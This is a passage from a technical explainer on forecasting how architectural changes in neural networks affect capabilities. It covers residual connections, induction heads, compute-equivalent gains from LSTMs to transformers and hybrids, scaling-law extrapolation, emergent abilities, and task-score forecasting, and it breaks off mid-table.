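The deeper plain network could have matched the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and using the other 16 to pass their input through unchanged. Yet it had a higher error even on its training images, so the problem was not overfitting, in which a network does well on its training data but poorly on new data. Training for three times as many steps didn't fix it. A common cause of such problems is gradients that vanish on the way back through many layers, but He and colleagues checked the gradients and found that they had a healthy size.

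A skip connection adds a block's input to its output:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

Here x is the input and F is what the block's layers compute. For the block to pass x through unchanged, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero, which is much easier than teaching several nonlinear layers to copy their input. In the versions compared above, the connection adds no weights, and with it, the deeper network beat the shallower one.

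The 2019 paper *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* repeated a simplified version of the comparison with ten random starts for each network. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied training loss by about 3.5 in plain networks and 1.5 in networks with skip connections. The 44-layer plain network worked only with a learning rate one-tenth of the others', so some of the difference may come from slower training.

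A paired test at 18 layers alone would have missed most of this gain, because the final errors differed by only 0.06 percentage points, compared with 3.51 points at 34 layers. The only early hint was that the 18-layer network with skip connections learned faster. If a change is meant to make training easier, evaluators should test it at several depths, including one where the old design already trains poorly.

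A network that trains easily can still do worse on new images than a smaller one. On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer network to a training error below 0.1%. Its test error was 7.93%, worse than the 6.43% of their best 110-layer network, and they attributed the difference to overfitting.

### Abrupt learning during training

Training may go a long time without visible progress before it finds an ability. The best-studied case in language models is induction heads, which are attention heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

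*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well the model uses earlier text. In models with at least two layers, most of this ability developed during a short period early in training. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Attention-only models with one layer did not form induction heads.

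Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that attention could match a token partly by the token before it. This let models with only one layer form induction heads, and their use of context improved as the heads formed. In small models, switching off the induction heads also removed much of this ability. For large models, the evidence that induction heads are its main cause is only correlational.

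The mechanism needs few parts. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studied it in a transformer with two attention layers, each with one head. The model left out the small networks that normally follow attention because the task did not need them.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examined such delays in an even smaller transformer, with one layer and one head. Given 16 numbers, the model had to copy the first and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The loss stayed nearly flat, then dropped suddenly to its lowest value. During the plateau, the model could already copy the first number but mostly repeated itself in the rest of its output. Meanwhile, the share of its attention on the right positions rose steadily.

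Gopalani and Hu confirmed that attention was the bottleneck by changing it during training. The model learned sooner when they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten, and later when they halved it. A model that started with attention weights from a finished run had no significant plateau. Starting with the finished weights of other parts made little difference.

On synthetic tasks, evaluators can sometimes detect progress before the score moves, by looking at partial answers or attention. To use attention, they must know the correct pattern in advance, which is rarely possible for an ability in ordinary language. Gopalani and Hu found the same repetition early in the training of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. But repetition is a general sign of early training, so an evaluator couldn't use it to predict which ability is about to appear.

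An abrupt drop in loss during a training run isn't a sudden gain in the sense used for forecasting, because a forecaster can correctly predict the finished model's performance without knowing when each ability will appear during training.

### How a paired test can mislead

Poor training settings can make a good architecture look useless. In early trials of state-based recall, Merrill and colleagues found that a learning rate of 0.001 made every architecture fail, including the hybrid that could solve the task. If every model fails, or results vary widely between seeds, the settings are a likely cause. Evaluators should tune each architecture separately, with the same number of attempts, because settings that suit the old design may not suit the new one.

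A model that has had too little training can look like one that is unable to learn the task. A model may need more training if it fails even at lengths it saw in training but gets the easy parts of the answer right. State-based recall took up to 200,000 training steps, ten times as many as state tracking. The state-tracking schedule also lengthened the sequences after fixed numbers of steps, whether or not a model had mastered the shorter ones, which may have contributed to the transformer's poor results. Evaluators should train a failing model for several times as long as the successful one needed.

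Shortcuts often produce scores that are well above chance but not perfect. In state-based recall, a model could ignore every swap, look up the bits at the five original positions, and guess whichever value is more common. If the positions are all different and the bits are random, this is right 69% of the time. The transformer scored 74% with 16 and 32 swaps, which is well above the 50% expected by chance but only about five points above this shortcut. Doing worse on an easier version of the task also suggests a shortcut. The linear RNN without negative eigenvalues scored 99% with eight swaps, a length it had trained on, but only 77% with four. A general method should have done at least as well on the shorter programs.

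The task may also allow a shortcut. Mishra and colleagues report that their nonlinear RNN perfectly tracked rearrangements of three objects at lengths it hadn't seen in training. This shows that it learned a method that extends to longer sequences, but five objects would be a stronger test because a fixed-depth transformer can in principle track three.

Test sequences that are too short can hide a real difference between models. On state tracking, the hybrid without negative eigenvalues scored 96% at 64 updates, the longest it had trained on, but fell to 36% at 128. On state-based recall, the ordinary linear RNN matched the hybrid's perfect score up to 32 swaps, then fell to 78% at 64. When both models are near-perfect, evaluators should increase the length until at least one fails. They should then compare that length with the lengths of the tasks they care about, because a difference that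 appears only at unrealistic lengths has little practical value.

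## Measuring whether the gain grows with scale

Tests on small models can show that training produces a new ability, but evaluators mostly care about models thousands of times larger. A compute saving measured on small models may stay the same, increase or vanish as models grow. To forecast a large model's capabilities, an evaluator has to estimate how the saving changes with compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain as a function

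Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old architecture reaches some loss with compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with compute C/f(C).

The reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor that would remain with unlimited resources. Suppose both architectures have the same floor, and their reducible losses are aC^(−α) for the old one and a′C^(−α′) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

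$$aC^{-\alpha}=a'\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-\alpha'}$$

Dividing by a′ and raising both sides to the power −1/α′ isolates C/f(C), and rearranging gives

$$f(C)=\left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/\alpha'}C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. The gain can still be large because the exponents are small. For example, if both exponents are 0.10, a 10% lower coefficient gives a gain of about 2.9.

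If the new exponent is larger, the gain grows with compute. As an invented example, let α be 0.08 and α′ be 0.10, so that f(C) grows as C to the power 0.2. If the gain is 5 at 10¹⁹ operations, it is about 16 times larger, or about 79, at 10²⁵. At 10¹⁵ operations, however, the gain is about 0.79, so the new architecture needs about 26% more compute than the old one. A developer who tested it only at that scale would probably have dropped it.

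The formula fails if the two architectures have different loss floors. If the old architecture's floor is higher, only the new architecture can reach losses below it, and the gain grows without limit as the target loss approaches that floor. Small differences between the floors therefore greatly affect long extrapolations, and they are hard to measure on small models.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

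The clearest reported case of a gain that grows with scale is the move from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of recurrent network, to the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used results from published models to estimate a single compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 for the transformer, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues later trained both architectures at many sizes to test whether a single number could describe the gain. The results below are from the November 2026 version of their paper.

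They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each architecture. They then fitted a power law to the lowest loss each architecture reached at each level of compute, using a loss floor of 1.9 for both.

| Architecture | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 0.089 | 74.9 |
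| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

As in the invented example, the newer architecture has the higher coefficient but also the higher exponent. With these values, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the modern transformer's gain. At a loss of 5.3, which the transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ operations, Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9. They measured a gain of 29 at a lower loss, and extrapolated a gain of 352 for the 2017-style transformer at a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. If the extrapolation is right, an evaluator who had treated the gain of 7.9 as a constant would have been wrong by a factor of more than 40.

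The figure of 352 is based on the assumption that developers divided compute between model size and training text as Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020, which meant using most extra compute for a larger model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the number of weights and the number of tokens should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. This gain grows with scale even though the architecture does not change, so growth with scale does not prove that a gain has an architectural cause.

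The original mistake also came partly from small experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that traced the mistake to choices such as which weights to count and how to tune models of different sizes. These choices distort results most for small models.

Multiplying 352 by 3.7 gives a combined gain of about 1,300 from the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer with the better balance of weights and text. This is how many times as much compute an LSTM would need to match that transformer when the transformer's compute is fixed at 1.3 × 10²². The function f(C) fixes the LSTM's compute instead, and with the fitted values it gives only about 230. Both numbers come from the same curves, so when a gain grows with scale, a forecast has to state which model's compute is held fixed.

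### Why the other gains were modest and did not multiply

Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested saved much less. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights and reverted one component at a time. The modern activation function (the nonlinear function inside each layer) gave a gain of 1.17 over the older one, and a newer way of encoding token positions gave 1.44. Normalization layers keep the numbers inside the network at a manageable size, and moving them from after each block to before it gave a gain of 1.87. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed the result by less than 5%.

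Forecasters often multiply such gains, which assumes that the changes do not interact. This is another linear analysis, because multiplying gains is the same as adding their logarithms. Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption by reverting four components at once. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

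They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the other parts no longer suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much the newer engine contributed. In the XOR example, ablations exaggerated the gain in the same way.

The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain. Comparing individual training curves instead of fitted power laws raises the combined gain from the four changes from 1.33 to 2.7, which is much closer to the product. The same comparison puts the gain over the LSTM at 5.9, which is further from the product. With both methods, multiplying the separate gains overestimated the total.

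Gundlach and colleagues conclude that these smaller improvements don't depend on scale, because the exponents of the two transformers are so close. But with the fitted values, even a difference of 0.004 would double the gain as scale grows by seven orders of magnitude.

### How reliable is the LSTM result?

The largest transformer run by Gundlach and colleagues used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so their 2023 figure requires extending the curves by a factor of about 65,000. They estimate total progress by 2023 at 3,360, which multiplies the gains above by those from smaller improvements. They tested how this total changes if the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations and changed only the slope, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient instead, it ranged from 17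 to 2.16 million. The first range is fairer, because the second method also changes the predicted losses where they had real measurements.

The formal error on each exponent is at most 0.001, much smaller than the 25% change in this check, but it does not include errors from poor tuning. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's curve. They did test a two-layer version, which performed worse than the one-layer version. Each training passage was only 128 tokens long, which probably helped the LSTM because its fixed memory would be a greater handicap on long texts. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one.

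A difference in floors can also be mistaken for a difference in exponents. If the LSTM's real floor were higher than 1.9, its loss would fall more and more slowly, and a fit that assumed 1.9 would underestimate its exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues let the floor vary, they got values near 1.9 for all three architectures, which is somewhat reassuring. But losses of 4 or 5 are far above the floor and provide little information about its value.

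A 2021 study of speech models by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, offers some independent support. It also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage probably grew with scale, but the 352 is a rough estimate. The true figure is probably in the hundreds, but it could be much lower or higher.

The gains from other changes may also depend on scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the network's weights. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design gives a constant gain of about 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies that found larger gains that grew with compute. The studies disagree on the size of the gain, with one estimating 7 at 10²² operations and the other 20 at 10²⁰. The essay also reports that filtering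 the training data helps when compute is scarce but does harm when there is enough of it, so a gain measured on small models may not survive at larger scale.

### The controlled hybrid comparison

The experiments behind Olmo Hybrid used larger models and isolated the effect of the architecture better. Merrill and colleagues used the families of small models described earlier, which had up to 1 billion weights. They measured the loss at seven sizes and at five points between 10 and 160 training tokens per weight, which gave 35 losses per architecture. They fitted the scaling law with separate terms for the number of weights N and the number of tokens D.

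The fitted exponents for the transformer and the hybrid did not clearly differ. The data exponent β was 0.21 for the transformer (95% interval 0.15 to 0.30) and 0.22 for the hybrid (0.18 to 0.27). These intervals are too wide to rule out a difference that would matter at large scale. They could not reveal a gap of 0.02, which was about the size of the gap between the LSTM and the transformer.

To compare the coefficients more precisely, they set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and fitted the other parameters. The data coefficient B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and the intervals did not overlap. With a coefficient 12% lower, the hybrid needs about 43% fewer tokens to bring the data term to the same value, because (83.7/94.9)^(1/0.22) is about 0.57.

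But the fixed-exponent fit also gave the hybrid a floor about 0.03 higher than the transformer's, while the fit with free exponents gave it a floor 0.05 lower. The floor and the coefficients are estimated from the same data, so an error in one can hide an error in the other. Taken literally, the fixed-exponent fit predicts that the transformer catches up at around 100 billion weights if both models train on 20 tokens per weight. It also predicts that the losses of the finished 7-billion-weight models are within about 0.01 of each other, but the hybrid's loss was about 0.03 lower. That favours the fit with free exponents, although one pair of large runs is not much evidence.

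The free fit gives these predictions when each architecture divides its compute between weights and tokens in the best way:

| Compute (operations) | Transformer loss | Hybrid loss | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.57 | 3.46 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.12 | 3.04 | −0.11 to −0.05 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.78 | 2.71 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| 10²¹ | 2.51 | 2.46 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| 10²² | 2.31 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 |
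| 10²³ | 2.15 | 2.12 | −0.17 to +0.11 |

The largest runs in the fit used about 10²¹ operations. The hybrid's advantage is clear up to 10²⁰, but from 10²¹ the interval for that advantage includes zero. At 10²² the data are compatible with the hybrid being anywhere from well ahead to slightly behind. The intervals may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the five losses at each size as independent even though they come from one training run.

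Merrill and colleagues describe token savings that grow with scale. They project that, to reach one fixed target loss, the transformer needs 1.32 times as many tokens as the hybrid at 1 billion weights and 1.89 times as many at 70 billion. But the interval excludes zero savings at only one of the six model sizes they list, 3 billion weights. The central losses in the table imply a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7 at 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²². A constant gain of that size therefore fits the evidence at least as well as a growing one.

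### How many yes-or-no abilities could produce a smooth curve

Merrill and colleagues use a 2023 model of learning by Eric Michaud and colleagues to explain why the ability to track swaps should improve the prediction of ordinary text. Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text consists of a huge number of separate tasks, that a network has either learned a task or not, and that predicting each token requires exactly one task.

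Number the tasks from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that task k accounts for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(s+1)), where s is positive. The smooth curve then follows in four steps:

1. After D tokens, the network has seen task k a number of times proportional to D·k^(−(s+1)).
2. If it needs T examples to learn a task, the rarest task it has learned has a rank proportional to (D/T)^(1/(s+1)).
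3. The share of tokens that require rarer tasks than that is proportional to the rank raised to the power −s.
4. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to (T/D)^β, where β = s/(s+1).

Each task switches from unlearned to learned, but the average over all of them falls as a power law.

Merrill and colleagues add expressivity by assuming that the architecture cannot express a fraction ε of the tasks. A network may still approximate such a task by memorizing common cases, but it then needs more examples, T′ instead of T. If learning a task lowers the loss on its tokens by Δ when the architecture can express it and by Δ′ when it cannot, the data coefficient is proportional to

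$$B_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\,T^{\beta}+\varepsilon\,\Delta'\,T'^{\beta}$$

For example, suppose β is 0.22, Δ′ equals Δ, and tasks an architecture cannot express need 100 times as many examples. If the old architecture could not express 8% of tasks and the new one can express every task, the coefficient falls by about 12%. That matches the fall from 94.9 to 83.7, but the match is only weak support for the theory, because many other combinations of ε and T′ would also produce it.

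In this theory, the exponent depends only on how common the different tasks are in the text, not on the architecture. Whether the compute-equivalent gain grows depends on the floor. If the old architecture can eventually learn every task by memorizing, both architectures have the same floor, and the new one's better data efficiency shifts the whole curve by a constant factor. If the old architecture can't fully learn some tasks, its floor is higher and the gain grows. Merrill and colleagues think the first case fits their results better, though they found no clear evidence on the floor either way. The theory conflicts with the different exponents that Gundlach and colleagues found for the LSTM and the transformer, unless those exponents really reflect a difference in floors.

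The most direct evidence against the theory is that removing negative eigenvalues barely changed how well the models scaled. Merrill and colleagues measured the average bits per byte each model needed to encode benchmark answers, where lower is better. With 1 billion weights, the transformer scored 0.682, the hybrid 0.669 and the hybrid without negative eigenvalues 0.667. Among purely recurrent networks, the version without negative eigenvalues did slightly better at six of the seven sizes.

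Other results fit the theory better. Hybrids that used Mamba-2, a less expressive linear RNN, did worse than those with Gated DeltaNet at every size. Merrill and colleagues also point out that Gated DeltaNet might be more expressive than a transformer even without negative eigenvalues, though this is still an open question. But Gated DeltaNet might also make training more stable. Until someone separates these explanations, evaluators should measure the scaling curve rather than derive a numerical forecast from a proof of greater expressivity.

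### How many sizes to test

Two model sizes are not enough to establish that a gain is growing, because any two measurements fit some growth rate exactly. A third size, well separated from the others, provides a check. In their study of small models, Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely spaced sizes over many close together. They fit a curve to two sizes and check whether it predicts a held-out third.

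The Mamba-2 hybrids show why the largest size matters most. They beat the transformer at all six sizes from 60 million to 760 million weights but lost at 1 billion, by 0.698 to 0.682. Models of the same nominal size differ somewhat in their actual number of weights, and a single odd run could explain the reversal. An evaluator with such a result should repeat the largest runs with new random seeds before trusting either the earlier trend or the reversal at 1 billion.

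Good tuning matters even more than the number of sizes. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million weights under many combinations of settings. They could not recover a reliable scaling law using the best of 4 or 16 combinations at each size. The law was visible but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate only with 256. Small models are the hardest to tune: 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Too little tuning therefore raises the loss of small models most and makes the fitted curve too steep. If this affects one architecture more than the other, it creates a false difference in exponents. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and extended the pattern to other sizes, a modest search by this standard.

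Evaluators can tune thoroughly at small scale because small runs take little compute. When weights and tokens grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so one run with a billion weights uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Evaluators can save more compute by using unfinished runs, but *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that a good fit needs runs that are at least 30 to 40% complete, and that training further often improves the fit.

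Even a well-tuned curve can be extrapolated only over a limited range. Lourie and colleagues could predict models about eight times as large as the largest in the fit, or about 60 times the compute. Further out, separate samples of runs from the same architecture gave very different forecasts, mainly because the fitted curves had different floors. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also explains that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance. If the exponent is off by 0.005, a forecast 100,000 times beyond the data misses the reducible loss by about 6%. With an exponent near 0.09, that is equivalent to almost a factor of two in compute.

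Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared transformers that normalize before each block with transformers that normalize after it. Normalizing before the block scaled better across the sizes they tested. Normalizing after it appeared to overtake at sizes far beyond the data if they gave each design its own floor, but not if they assumed a common one. They preferred normalizing before the block because it did better at the sizes they had measured and was easier to tune.

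An evaluator should not rely on an extrapolation if the predicted winner changes with the assumed floor, or if the curve misses a held-out larger run by more than its stated error. Even small errors are a warning if they form a pattern, which *From Approximation to Emergence* notes can mean the curve has missed a change of regime. Changing the training data or optimiser between the small runs and the large one also undermines the forecast, because the curve describes only the conditions under which it was fitted.

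If the target model will use more than about 100 times the compute of the largest test, the evaluator should usually keep two forecasts, one with a constant gain and one with a gain that keeps growing at the measured rate. In the invented example, the evaluator would plan for gains of both 5 and 79 at 10²⁵ operations. One more pair of runs at 10²¹ operations would help to choose between the forecasts, because the gain there would be 5 if it is constant and about 13 if it is growing.

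## Turning an efficiency gain into a forecast of task scores

Evaluators set their thresholds on what a model can do, so they need to convert a forecast of loss or compute savings into task scores. The simplest method is to treat the new model as an old one trained with f times as much compute, where f is the compute-equivalent gain. Where the old architecture's score rises by s points each time compute doubles, the new model should score about s × log₂ f points higher than an old one trained with the same compute. For example, a gain of 1.5 and a slope of 4 points per doubling give an improvement of about 2.3 points.

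This conversion assumes that the slope stays constant and that the new architecture helps equally with every task. Often neither is true.

### How steady improvement produces a steep score

Many tasks give credit only if every step is right. If a task has n steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps, that gives:

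| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

A model at 0.80 would complete about one task in a 100-task test, and none about a third of the time. An evaluator who saw only the final scores might conclude that the model had no ability, even though it gets most steps right.

The same arithmetic shows how much an efficiency gain can do. Let ℓ be the loss on one step, −ln p, so that the score S is e^(−nℓ). If a new architecture multiplies the loss on every step by r, then

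$$S_{\text{new}}=S_{\text{old}}^{\,r}$$

The number of steps cancels out of the forecast. Suppose that ten times as much compute halves the loss on each step. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 then raises a score from 12% to 35%. A gain of 1.5, which is closer to what most architectural changes bring, raises it only to 15%, and adds at most about 4.5 percentage points whatever the starting score. A modest gain spread evenly over the steps therefore doesn't produce a sudden jump, even on an all-or-nothing test.

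An uneven gain can raise task scores sharply. If a model is 99% reliable on each of 19 steps but only 5% reliable on the twentieth, it completes 4% of tasks. If a new architecture makes it 99% reliable on that step too, the score rises to 82%. The difficult step might require following a long series of variable updates. Such steps may be too rare in ordinary text to affect the average loss.

The formula pⁿ holds only if the steps are independent, which they rarely are. A model might get every step right on 80% of tasks and only half the steps right on the rest. Its average reliability per step is still 0.90, but it completes 80% of the tasks instead of the 12% the formula predicts. Models that check their work can also recover from errors. Evaluators can test for independence by measuring success on tasks of several lengths. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the logarithm of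 the score falls linearly with the number of steps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, several model families trained with around 10²² operations did no better than guessing, but they clearly beat chance at 3 to 5 × 10²³.

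Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. They explained the jumps with the calculation above, treating each token as a step, though they conceded that tokens are not independent. When they counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the same answers showed smooth improvement with scale. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance on the original metric.

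They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with a harsh enough metric.

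Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. In their analysis, loss on the answers improved in small models while the scores stayed flat, but this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also pointed out that jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answered this second point by showing that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

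Later work supports a position between the two. Lourie and colleagues, in their study of small models, cite evidence that a well-chosen metric removes some but not all irregular scaling. A survey quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that researchers still do not fully understand how scale and architecture interact when new abilities appear.

A smooth metric is useful to evaluators mainly because they can extrapolate it. The jump in the final score still matters, since a program with one wrong line may not run. The dispute is mostly about models of different sizes within one family. Even if smooth improvement explained every jump within a family, a new architecture could still follow a different curve.

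One example in Wei and colleagues shows the risk of blaming the architecture too quickly. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later beat chance without such a change in architecture. But scale doesn't explain every gain. A smaller PaLM model beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models, trained with more compute, did not. Better data or a different architecture could explain this, and nobody has run the ablations that would separate the two.

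### Which forecasting methods survive a change of architecture

Partial-credit metrics are the easiest to apply to a new architecture, because an evaluator can count correct steps, or record the probability of the right answer, in small models of any architecture. Converting these metrics back to an all-or-nothing score is less reliable, because the result depends on whether errors cluster in a few problems or spread over many, and a new architecture may change that.

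Another way to get information from models that score zero is to make the test easier by degrees. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models part of a worked solution and measured how accuracy rose with the size of the hint. They then fitted one surface to compute and hints together:

$$\text{accuracy}=\max\big(F,\;L+(A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)\big)$$

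C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the size of the hint, and σ is the S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is a floor for models that are only guessing, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and the three βs set its position and steepness. The forecast for the original test is the value at H = 0.

They tried this on Delphi, a family of models built for scaling research, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used a variant in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, they forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of its true score, 25.9%. A standard fit to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across all their model families and three benchmarks,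 hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

The method has practical limits. Forecasts for Delphi missed by 10.2 points on average when they used a single training run at most of the compute levels, compared with 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several runs. Weak models may also be unable to use a hint. Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at most 12% even when given the whole solution.

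Each of these surfaces describes a single family, so a fit to transformers doesn't forecast scores for hybrids. The evaluator needs hinted scores from small versions of the new architecture. Hints could also distort comparisons between architectures, because a written hint helps only a model that can retrieve it. A linear RNN with poor recall might gain less from the same hint without being worse at mathematics.

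Fine-tuning small models works in a similar way. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Charlie Snell and colleagues that trains a model family on varying amounts of task data and fits a law to the results. This method also requires small versions of the new architecture, which may respond to fine-tuning differently from models with the old architecture. Even much smaller changes can alter how a model responds. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. Some had similar loss before fine-tuning but different reasoning scores afterward, and in some cases the model with the lower loss performed worse after fine-tuning.

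If the old architecture's loss-to-score curve also held for the new one, the evaluator could forecast the new model's loss and read its score from that curve, which would save the most work. The best evidence that the curve can carry over is *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved versions of models during training, to compare loss on general text with loss on the right answers to test questions. Replacing a transformer with Mamba barely moved the curve relating the two losses, while changing the training data moved it a lot. Lourie and colleagues build on this result by assuming that models with the same loss on the same data have the same capabilities, even if their architectures differ.

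That assumption goes further than the evidence. Mayilvahanan and colleagues predicted the loss on answers, not the share of answers a model gets right, and the models they trained themselves had only about 420 million weights. They also mention a possible exception, a method that gradually deepens a network starting from the layers of a smaller one and changes how loss translates into accuracy.

More importantly, their tests were mostly short questions about knowledge and common sense. Larger experiments that tested recall directly found clear differences between architectures. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) reports 64 training runs with 1.3 to 8 billion weights. Linear RNNs matched or beat transformers on an average of 13 standard benchmarks, but every linear RNN did worse than transformers of the same size at finding a person's year of birth in 500 tokens of background text.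 *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern at 8 billion weights. Mamba kept up on many standard tasks but did worse on copying and on MMLU. An earlier paper in Allen-Zhu's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), reports that Mamba often has the lower loss early in training yet does poorly on complex reasoning.

These results are compatible if the old curve holds for tasks that don't depend much on the operation that changed. An evaluator could have predicted that recall tasks would be an exception, because a fixed-size memory is known to limit recall. Without that analysis, the average of 13 benchmarks would have suggested that the linear RNNs were at least as capable.

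Allen-Zhu also found that small runs on real text can miss differences between architectures that matter at larger scale. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, carefully tuned architectures mostly scored alike. With 1 trillion tokens or more, a small addition that mixes information between neighbouring tokens consistently helped transformers. At 8 billion weights, it cut the tokens needed for the same MMLU score by about 30%. This benefit had already appeared on synthetic tasks in models with fewer than 100 million weights. Similar scores in one small run on real text are therefore weak evidence that two architectures will perform equally well at larger scale.

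Some methods fit a common pattern to the scores of many public model families. These methods assume that abilities rise together as they did in earlier models, but in the linear RNNs they did not. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that most existing methods need either models of several sizes or scores well above chance, and a new architecture may have neither.

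Patel and colleagues instead run a model over an expert's written solution and record how closely its predictions match each token. They combined 80 such measures to rank 18 models from six families on benchmarks left out of the fit. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. This method depends less on the old architecture's scaling curve, but it ranks models without predicting their scores, and someone has to train the model first. It could still provide a warning partway through a large training run. In a separate test, they extended accuracy forecasts over an 18-fold range of compute with about half the error of earlier methods.

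### The hybrid comparison as a test

Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, the two 7-billion-weight models compared earlier, show how well these ideas would have worked. Merrill and colleagues tested both models after the main phase of training and again after mid-training, a further phase on selected data. The last four tests in the table were not used to develop Olmo 3.

| Test | Olmo 3, main phase | Hybrid, main phase | Olmo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
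|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU) | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.9 | 68.6 |
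| LBPP (programming problems) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| DM Math (mathematics problems) | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

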